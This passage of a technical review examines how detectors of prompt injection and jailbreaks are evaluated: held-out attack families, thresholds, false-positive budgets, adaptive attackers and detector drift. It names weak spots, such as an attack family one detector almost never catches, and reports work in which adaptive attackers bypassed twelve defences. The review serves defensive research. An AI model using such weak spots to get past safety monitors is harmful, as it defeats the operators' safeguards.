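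Removing all 14 shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points. Fomin suggests that other features carry the same information and does not claim that these 14 cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies also had little effect on overall held-out accuracy. Training against a classifier that predicts the dataset added 0.4 points, but the results for individual datasets were unstable. Reweighting the datasets or attack categories lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points, and balancing the classes changed almost nothing. Deleting the shortcut features on Gemma raised accuracy the most, by 0.7 points.

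The most informative failure was removing the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset. This lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by 0.02. Accuracy on one email-injection dataset rose by 21.4 points, but accuracy on the tool-injection dataset InjecAgent fell by 34.4. Fomin concludes that the information identifying a dataset partly overlaps with the information identifying an attack, so removing one damages the other. Fomin did not tune these remedies exhaustively, so a better version of one might still work.

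### A separate threshold for each test set

Whoever deploys a detector has to set its threshold before knowing which kind of outlier will arrive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that image benchmarks often treat each outlier dataset as a separate classification task with its own threshold.

Many papers report the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, which can leave unclear whether the threshold was set from clean data or from outliers, because papers differ in which class they treat as positive. If clean images are the positives, the threshold lets 95% of them pass and is the same for every test. If outliers are the positives, the threshold catches 95% of the outliers in each test, so it changes from one dataset to the next.

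Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured the effect with ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They first gave each outlier dataset the threshold at which the miss rate equals the false-positive rate, then tried two thresholds that were the same for all datasets:

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Missed, TinyImageNet | Missed, SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate for each dataset | 4.7% and 18.5% | 4.7% | 18.5% |
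| Set from clean images | 5.0% | 4.3% | 50.9% |
| Set with CIFAR-100 as outliers | 19.6% | 0.5% | 17.0% |

If each test had its own threshold, about 14% of clean images would pass in the TinyImageNet test but be flagged in the SVHN test. An operator who could accept 5% false positives would miss half of the SVHN images, not 18.5%. The threshold set with CIFAR-100 catches most of the SVHN images, but only because it flags almost four times as many clean images.

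In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) list separate thresholds among the common faults in tests of prompt-injection detectors. They work for the company that makes the detector Gate, and they report its main results at one threshold across 16 datasets. But when they compare Gate with competitors, they choose a new threshold on each test set to match the competitor's published false-positive rate. On BIPIA, this raises Gate's F1 from 80.2% to 91.9%, above a competitor's 88.0%.

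Matching the rates is a sensible aim, but Goehausen and Sousa picked the threshold on the same 125 inputs they used to score the detector. Their target was a false-positive rate of 0.0%. Setting the threshold just above the highest clean score in the test meets that target, but the next clean email may score higher. They acknowledge that this procedure somewhat overstates the result.

Fomin found that the best threshold for F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Part of that range may reflect the share of attacks in each dataset rather than the detector. Attacks make up 95% of Fomin's BIPIA data, so flagging every input would give an F1 of 0.98 there.

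### Detection at unequal false-positive rates

One threshold for all test sets still doesn't make two detectors comparable if one of them raises far more false alarms. Fomin compares the Llama probe, trained without the dataset under test, with Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which flags 0.4% of the benign prompts. At its default threshold, the probe flags 6.8%. These are the detection rates:

| Attacks | Prompt Guard 2, 0.4% false positives | Probe, 6.8% | Probe, 0.4% |
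| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 69.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 71.2% | 20.4% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 66.7% | 20.5% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 79.2% | 11.5% |

The probe leads on three of the four kinds of attack at its default threshold but on only one at equal false-positive rates. Fomin lists as a contribution that the probe beats Prompt Guard 2 on indirect injections at equal rates, but the paper's own figures at equal rates contradict this. At a 3% false-positive rate, the probe beats another guard model, LlamaGuard, on indirect injections (60.4% against 27.4%) and jailbreaks (55.6% against 28.9%). Which detector is better therefore depends on the allowed false-positive rate as well as the attack.

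Detectors with similar detection rates can also perform very differently when compared at the same false-positive rate. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, PIGuard caught 73.1% of one set of AgentDojo injections at its default threshold, with a 20.0% false-positive rate, and a language-model judge caught 77.5%, with a 6.7% false-positive rate. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 2.1% and the judge caught 57.4%.

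### If future attacks resemble known ones

Holding out a whole attack family can understate the value of labelled attacks. Attackers reuse methods that work, so the next attack an operator sees may well belong to a family already in the labelled set.

Fomin's data give some idea of how much it helps to train on datasets similar to the test set. A further test held out whole categories, so that a detector tested on one set of harmful requests had not trained on the other set either. Accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6% on harmful requests, but only from 70.8% to 69.8% on jailbreaks and from 62.3% to 61.6% on indirect injections. On one of the indirect-injection datasets, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other two were left out of training. Training on one dataset evidently doesn't always help with another in the same category.

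The form of the input may matter more than whether the detector has trained on the same instructions. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but as short prompts. When *Passing the Test You Trained On* placed all 62 inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing instructions it had trained on and 55.8% of the rest. The detector Horizon-Labs caught all of these outputs at a 1% false-positive rate, and 82.2% of the AgentDojo injections. A search of five of its training sources found none of InjecAgent's instructions and none of AgentDojo's attack templates, but it had trained on other instructions planted in documents and tool responses.

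The objection is right for some attacks, and a random split is the relevant test for an operator who expects the same attacks in the same form. The simplest response is to report both figures. The gap between them shows how much of the detector's measured performance depends on future attacks resembling past ones.

### Clean inputs change as well

Holding out a dataset can remove its clean inputs from the tuning data as well as its attacks. The drop in the detector's performance then combines missed attacks with extra false alarms, which need different fixes.

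Fomin's headline AUROC doesn't separate the effect of unseen attacks from that of unseen benign data, but the datasets with a single class make it possible to estimate each. The password dataset contains only attacks, so leaving it out does not change the clean training data. Detection on it was 99.5% when the classifier had trained on other prompts from the dataset and 79.4% when it had not. The Enron emails are all benign, and leaving them out of training raised the false-positive rate on them from 0.8% to 17.4%. Both effects are large, although the comparisons are approximate because they use different samples from each dataset.

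At the default threshold, the false-positive rate on unfamiliar benign datasets ranged from 0.4% on Dolly to 17.4% on Enron. Even these rates may be too low, because some of the supposedly new clean prompts were familiar. Fomin found that 10.5% of the data were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign.

Fomin also reports a gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes, so single-class datasets don't create the whole problem. This result doesn't separate the effect of new attacks from the effect of new clean inputs, because holding out any of these five datasets changes both. A better design would hold out attack families while keeping the clean data fixed, then change the clean data in a separate test.

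### Scores from seventeen classifiers

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains a new classifier for each dataset it leaves out. Fomin's figure of 0.912 is calculated from the pooled scores of all these classifiers, so it often reflects a comparison between an attack scored by one classifier and a benign prompt scored by another.

Suppose one classifier gives its attack a score of 0.4 and its clean input 0.1, and a second gives its attack 0.9 and its clean input 0.6. Each has an AUROC of 1. Pooling their scores gives four pairs of an attack and a clean input. In one of these pairs the clean input scores higher (0.6 against 0.4), so the pooled AUROC is only 0.75.

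*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) calls such pooling very risky. The error also tends to go in one direction. Leaving out an attack dataset makes attacks rarer in training, which can lower all of the resulting classifier's scores, including those for the held-out attacks. Leaving out a benign dataset can raise the scores instead. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) warns that this kind of bias can heavily affect results from pooled predictions.

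*Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of eye-movement data, measures the bias by shuffling the labels, which should give an AUROC of about 0.5. In a task where every participant had a single label, the pooled AUROC averaged 0.41 when the folds had unequal class proportions and was 0.48 to 0.49 when the folds were balanced.

Fomin's eleven single-class datasets are an extreme case of unequal folds. Fomin gives the two classes equal total weight in training, which should remove much of the bias, but does not justify the pooling. The random splits have little of this bias because their training sets are so similar, so any remaining bias would exaggerate the 8.4-point gap. Large failures do occur even without pooling. Within each of the six mixed datasets, where a single classifier supplies all the scores, Fomin reports AUROCs ranging from 0.994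 down to 0.655.

Averaging the AUROCs of individual datasets avoids the mixing only if every dataset contains both classes, because AUROC is undefined for a single class. A better solution is to have every classifier score the same clean test set, which none of them has trained on, and to compare each held-out family only with the clean scores from the classifier trained without that family.

The results can be averaged with equal weight on each attack family. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that a pooled figure describes a randomly chosen observation, while an average that weights groups equally describes a randomly chosen group. An operator worried about a new attack family needs the equally weighted average.

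### A protocol for testing a tuned detector

These steps avoid the problems above:

1. Set aside clean inputs for choosing the threshold, and a separate fresh set for the final test. Include clean inputs from a source that the builder has not used.
2. Hold out whole attack families, with their close variants, from training, from the choice of settings and from the choice of threshold.
3. Fix one threshold and use it for every test set, as *Confidently Wrong* does.
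4. Report the realised false-positive rate on the fresh clean inputs, separately for each source.
5. Report detection for each held-out family and name the worst one.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with different tuning attacks and report the spread.
7. Run a detector built and calibrated without attacks at the same realised false-positive rate, and report its results beside the others.

The second step is easy to get wrong. For three of the four language models, Fomin chose the layer that gave the best accuracy on the held-out datasets, so those datasets were not strictly unseen. Such choices can change accuracy a great deal. On Llama, accuracy on BIPIA was 7.4% with layer 19 and 63.1% with layer 31.

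Adding a third attack family to the earlier example shows why the last three steps are needed. Clean scores again follow N(0,1), and the three families follow N(1.5,1), N(2.5,1) and N(4,1). A builder tunes the threshold for balanced accuracy on one family and tests on the other two. Brackets mark the family used for tuning:

| Threshold set on | False-positive rate | Detection, mean 1.5 | Detection, mean 2.5 | Detection, mean 4 |
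| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean 1.5 | 22.7% | (77%) | 96% | 99.9% |
| Mean 2.5 | 10.6% | 60% | (89%) | 99.7% |
| Mean 4 | 2.3% | 31% | 69% | (98%) |
| Clean inputs, 5% budget | 5.0% | 44% | 80% | 99% |

Detection averages 88% on the tuning families and 76% on the held-out ones. The worst held-out result is 31%, and it would have been 96% if the builder had happened to tune on the weakest attack, but neither figure can be seen from the averages. As before, the rows differ only in the number of false alarms allowed.

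The detection rate for the worst attack family needs a confidence interval, because picking the lowest of several noisy results exaggerates the detector's weakness. If a detector's true detection rate were 80% for each of twelve families, and the test contained 50 attacks from each, the lowest measured rate would be about 71% on average.

A family of inputs on which a detector does well can also contain much harder cases. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) studied several detectors that separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers almost perfectly. They trained an image generator on the house numbers and searched its output for the images that each detector scored as most normal. On these images, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.893. The AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector with settings tuned on house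 numbers fell from 0.993 to 0.169.

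## Choosing a threshold when future attacks are unknown

Even a careful test covers only attacks that already exist, so an operator has to make an assumption about how future attacks will relate to them. This assumption matters only if the operator still has to choose the score, the false-positive budget, or how to divide a budget among several scores. With a single fixed score and a fixed budget, the lowest permitted threshold is best against every attack.

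### Three assumptions about future attacks

Future attacks may resemble the known ones, or they may come from a wider mix of families, some of them new. Or an attacker may try many methods and keep using the one the detector catches least often.

Suppose clean scores follow N(0,1) and the one known family follows N(4,1). The wider mix has equal parts of three families with means of 1.5, 2.5 and 4. One input in 1,000 is an attack, and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. These thresholds minimise the expected cost:

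| Assumption | Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection, mean 1.5 | Detection, mean 2.5 | Detection, mean 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like the known family | 2.58 | 0.5% | 14% | 47% | 92% |
| Equal mix of three | 2.34 | 1.0% | 20% | 56% | 95% |
| Attacker picks the least detected | 2.28 | 1.1% | 22% | 59% | 96% |

The third row depends only on the weakest family, because that family has the lowest detection rate at every threshold. The three thresholds are close together, and each catches less than a quarter of that family.

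Planning for the worst case can also raise the threshold. If the attacker also has a family of attacks with a mean score of 1, the worst-case threshold rises to 2.80, as in the earlier table of tuned thresholds. If the attacker can make attacks whose scores look exactly like clean scores, the policy with the lowest loss here is never to raise an alarm, and the operator needs a better score.

The assumption has more influence when a detector has several scores. In the earlier example with two scores, attack A shifts only the first and attack B only the second, and the total budget is 5%:

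| Assumption | Budget for score 1 | Budget for score 2 | Detection, attack A | Detection, attack B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All future attacks are like A | 5% | 0% | 91% | 5% |
| 80% like A, 20% like B | 3.75% | 1.25% | 89% | 78% |
| Attacker picks the least detected | 2.5% | 2.5% | 85% | 85% |

Allowing for some attacks like B loses only 2 points on A and gains 73 on B. However, the 80% is a guess that known attacks can't confirm. The worst-case split doesn't need that guess, but it still requires a list of the attacks that might occur.

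### Why the average is the wrong target

If the attacker can choose the attack family, the operator should look at the lowest detection rate across families instead of the average. On Llama-3, for example, MTK catches almost no SAA prompts, so an attacker could send only those. MTK's average over twelve families doesn't show this, and improving detection of the other eleven would raise the average without making this attacker's task any harder.

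Attackers who adapt to a defence have often defeated it. Fomin cites work in which such attackers bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, test detectors against an attacker who can choose among several attacks. They attack each image in up to 13 ways, discard the versions that fail to fool the classifier, and count a detection only if the detector flags every remaining version. On CIFAR-10, a detector based on natural scene statistics had AUROCs of 96.0% and 97.3% against groups of 12 attacks from three related methods. When they added one attack from a different method, at an intermediate attack size, the detector's AUROC was 9.4%.

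Their alternative combines four simple detectors, each trained on a different version of PGD. If q_k is the probability that detector k assigns to an image being an attack, the combined probability q is the one that solves

min over q, max over k, KL(q_k ‖ q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the detectors give an image probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5% and 90%, the combined probability is about 43%, compared with a plain average of 24.5%. Low probabilities from three detectors therefore do less to offset a high probability from the one that detects the attack.

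On the group of 13 attacks, the combination had an AUROC of 88.9%. It still flagged 41% of clean images when set to catch 95% of the attacks, and it did slightly worse than scene statistics on the two groups of 12 attacks. The method protects against the worst case only among attacks that at least one of its detectors detects.

### Using known attacks within a fixed budget

An operator can use known attacks to choose a detection score without letting them determine the false-positive rate. The operator first sets a false-positive budget based on how many false alarms are tolerable, then uses clean inputs to compute a threshold for each candidate score that meets this budget. The operator then deploys the score that catches the most known attacks at that budget, or the one that performs best on the attack family it detects least well.

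The comparison should use the detection rate at the budget, since a score with a better AUROC may catch fewer attacks there. *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (2025) raises a similar concern about an earlier method that picks the score that best separates inliers from outliers. That score may not find the most outliers within the permitted error rate.

Choosing between scores can also push the false-positive rate above its limit. Suppose 20 equally good scores each get a threshold meant to give a 5% false-positive rate, all set from the same 200 clean inputs, and chance makes some of those thresholds too low. The scores with the lowest thresholds catch the most attacks, so the operator will tend to pick one of them. If the errors are independent, the chosen score's true false-positive rate will be about 8%. The operator can prevent this by computing the final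 threshold from a second set of clean inputs, but this requires more data. The chosen score may still work well only on the known attacks.

Results on known attacks are sometimes a reason to change the false-positive budget, as with the SAA prompts that a slightly lower threshold would have caught. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* derives a confidence bound on the false-positive rate that holds at every threshold at once, so the operator can look at the attack results before choosing one. With 10,000 clean inputs, a simple bound of this type (the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality) guarantees with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate at every threshold. That margin is tolerable for a budget of 5%, but it is twelve times a budget of 0.1%, which makes the bound useless there.

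In *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026) use even the inputs under test to help choose the score. The candidates include scores built from clean data alone, trained with labelled outliers, or trained on clean and unlabelled data. They pair each test input with a fresh clean input and choose the score by a rule that gives the same result if the two are swapped. The clean inputs in these pairs then give a fair estimate of the number of false alarms.

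This method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. It processes inputs in batches and needs one extra clean input for each test input. It works poorly when attacks are rare. Its estimate of the false discovery rate adds one to the count of false alarms before dividing by the number of alarms, so it cannot meet a 5% limit with fewer than 20 alarms. A batch with only a handful of attacks will therefore usually produce no alarms.

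### Estimating misses from held-out families

Known attacks can also help estimate how much of a new attack family the detector will miss. Suppose an operator tests a detector built without attacks on twelve families, and the lowest detection rate is 40%. If the next family is exchangeable with those twelve, the chance that the detector will catch less than 40% of it is at most 1/13, or about 8%. Conformal p-values rest on the same argument, applied to individual inputs instead of families. Lowering the bound to 5% requires 19 families.

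The argument fits the second assumption but not the third, because an attacker who searches for a weakness does not choose attack families at random. It also fails if many of the families are variants of one another. If the detector is trained on attacks, the operator has to retrain it for each held-out family, and the guarantee is then only approximate.

### Several scores and a review queue

Dividing the budget equally among several scores protects against attacks that show up in only one of them. The detection rate falls slowly as scores are added. If an attack shifts one of several independent scores by 3, the detection rate at a total budget of 5% is 91% with one score, 85% with two, 68% with ten and 42% with a hundred.

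When the false-positive budget is split equally among scores that often flag the same clean inputs, part of it goes unused. To use the rest, the operator can convert each score to a conformal p-value, take the smallest for each input, and apply the quantile rule to those smallest values on separate clean inputs. Combining scores doesn't help against an attack that leaves every score unchanged.

The operator can also use two thresholds, blocking the highest scores and sending borderline ones to review. If clean scores follow N(0,1), blocking scores above 3.09 affects 0.1% of clean inputs, and reviewing scores between 1.645 and 3.09 affects another 4.9%. If 100,000 inputs include 100 attacks with scores from N(1.5,1), the detector blocks about 6 attacks, sends about 39 to review along with about 4,900 clean inputs, and lets the other 55 or so through. Reviewers would see about 127 clean inputs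 for every attack and might well miss some attacks.

Known attacks can help set the lower threshold, as they did for the first stage of Anthropic's two-stage classifier. If the review is an automatic check, the attacks it misses add to those the first stage misses.

### Testing whether attacks still match known sources

An operator who tuned a detector on known attacks needs to notice when new attacks stop resembling them. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian and colleagues test for this in a stream of attack prompts by checking whether any single known source could have produced the recent ones. A source is one attack method applied to one language model.

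1. For each known source, the detector measures how far the new prompt's activations lie from that source. It converts the distance to a conformal p-value using held-out prompts from the source.
2. It averages −log p for each source over the last ten prompts.
3. It takes the minimum of these averages, which belongs to the source that fits best.
4. It raises an alarm when this minimum reaches a threshold τ three times in a row.

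Prompts from a known source have roughly uniform p-values against that source, so their average −log p is about 1. In the main experiment, the threshold τ was 2.556, so an alarm required the geometric mean of the last ten p-values to be below about 0.08 for every known source.

The false-alarm guarantee requires τ to exceed μ_j, the mean of −log p against source j for prompts that really come from source j. Once the last twelve prompts all come from that source, the chance of an alarm at any given time is at most

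exp(−2 · 30² · (τ − μ_j)² / (82 · b_j²)), with b_j = log(n_j + 1)

Here n_j is the number of calibration prompts from source j, the 30 comes from three windows of ten prompts, and the 82 accounts for their overlap. With 100 calibration prompts and μ_j = 1, the bound is about 8%. The experiment produced no alarms in 1,835 streams from a single known source, so the bound is very loose. In practice, the caps on alarms in validation streams determine τ.

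Qian and colleagues held out each of eleven attack methods in turn, using four language models. Each test stream contained 500 prompts from a known source followed by 500 from the unseen one. The version described above detected the change in 45.8% of the streams (95% interval 34% to 63%). A second version, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected it in 64.8% (49% to 79%). The uncertainty is large because there were only eleven methods. The missed sources were mostly close to a known one, and detection had a correlation of 0.98 with a measure of distance from the nearest known source.

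They also replayed recorded streams against one language model, with MTK or Prompt-Guard-2 as the existing detector. When the system escalated every prompt after an alarm, it intercepted an extra 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded. This assumes that escalation prevents the harmful answer.

Escalating more prompts can never reduce the number of interceptions, so a positive gain here is not evidence for the method. Of the additional prompts escalated, 5% to 8% were successful jailbreaks, compared with 5.9% of all prompts in those streams. The monitor seems to find streams that contain a new jailbreak method without picking out the dangerous prompts within them. Qian and colleagues also tested a simpler rule based on the existing detectors' scores. It intercepted nothing extra, but its false-alarm setting differed from the monitor's.

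The test assumes that its input is a stream of attack prompts. Benign prompts don't resemble known attacks either, so they would probably set off the alarm in ordinary traffic. An operator would first need another detector to separate attacks from benign prompts, and any new attack that this detector missed would never reach the test.

### How quickly detectors go out of date

For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks initially and 5.5% nine months later.

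Retraining the detector every week, with its own predictions as labels, raised detection over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7% at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Retraining with human labels gave the same result. Changing only the threshold could not have raised detection this much at that false-positive rate.

This success depended on attacks changing slowly. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, so many of the jailbreaks in a given week had probably appeared before with a different harmful request. Self-training also needs a good initial detector. When the initial labels covered only one week, monthly retraining raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 95.5% to just 95.6%, at a 0.3% false-positive rate.

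For two automated attacks that were absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. A separate monitor caught 51% and 79% of them by checking whether a suspicious prompt also made a model answer other harmful questions. The monitor can act only after the model has produced a harmful answer, so it is better suited to finding new attacks than to blocking them. Piet and colleagues assume throughout that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

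Evidence from neighbouring fields is mixed on whether detectors keep catching attacks that appear after training. *DRIFT* (2026) finds that detectors of domain names generated by malware miss many more of them as time passes, and that yearly retraining helps only briefly. But the detector of manipulative web pages in *PP3D* (2025) caught 97.8% of attacks collected well after its training, at a 1% false-positive rate. One possible reason is that such pages still have to persuade a person, which limits how much they can change.

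Recalibrating on fresh clean inputs takes less work than retraining, but it may restore the false-positive rate without restoring the detection rate. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), a study of attacks on an industrial system, a recalibrated model met its false-positive target and caught two of six attacks. The model had caught about half of the attacks in the original data, so six attacks are too few to show that detection declined.

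*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written partly by employees of the security company Sangfor, describes a guardrail that the company retrains for each new threat. Staff confirm the threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and benign training examples, and Sangfor retrains the guardrail on a selection of them and the data from earlier threats. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand, and it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026. Sangfor deploys a new version only if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

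Training the guardrail on other threats only slightly improved its detection of a new one. On harmful requests disguised in mathematical notation, its F1 was 58% at the start, 69% after five rounds of training on other threats, and 97% after a round on this one. Benign training examples were important too. The guardrail originally caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but flagged 67% of harmless ones. After training on both kinds, it caught 98% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones.

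To find threats that nobody has reported, the system measures how far each input lies from the training data. It keeps inputs beyond the 99th percentile of the distances within the training data and sends clusters of at least 30 to human reviewers. Even if new inputs had the same distribution as the training data, this threshold would keep about 1,000 of every 100,000, so reviewers need the clustering to make their work manageable.

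Novelty detectors can also miss a threat completely. One rival system retrains only when its novelty detector fires, and the detector never fired on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language. The system's F1 on one of them was 19%. Ming and colleagues say that in practice people learn of such gaps mainly through customers.
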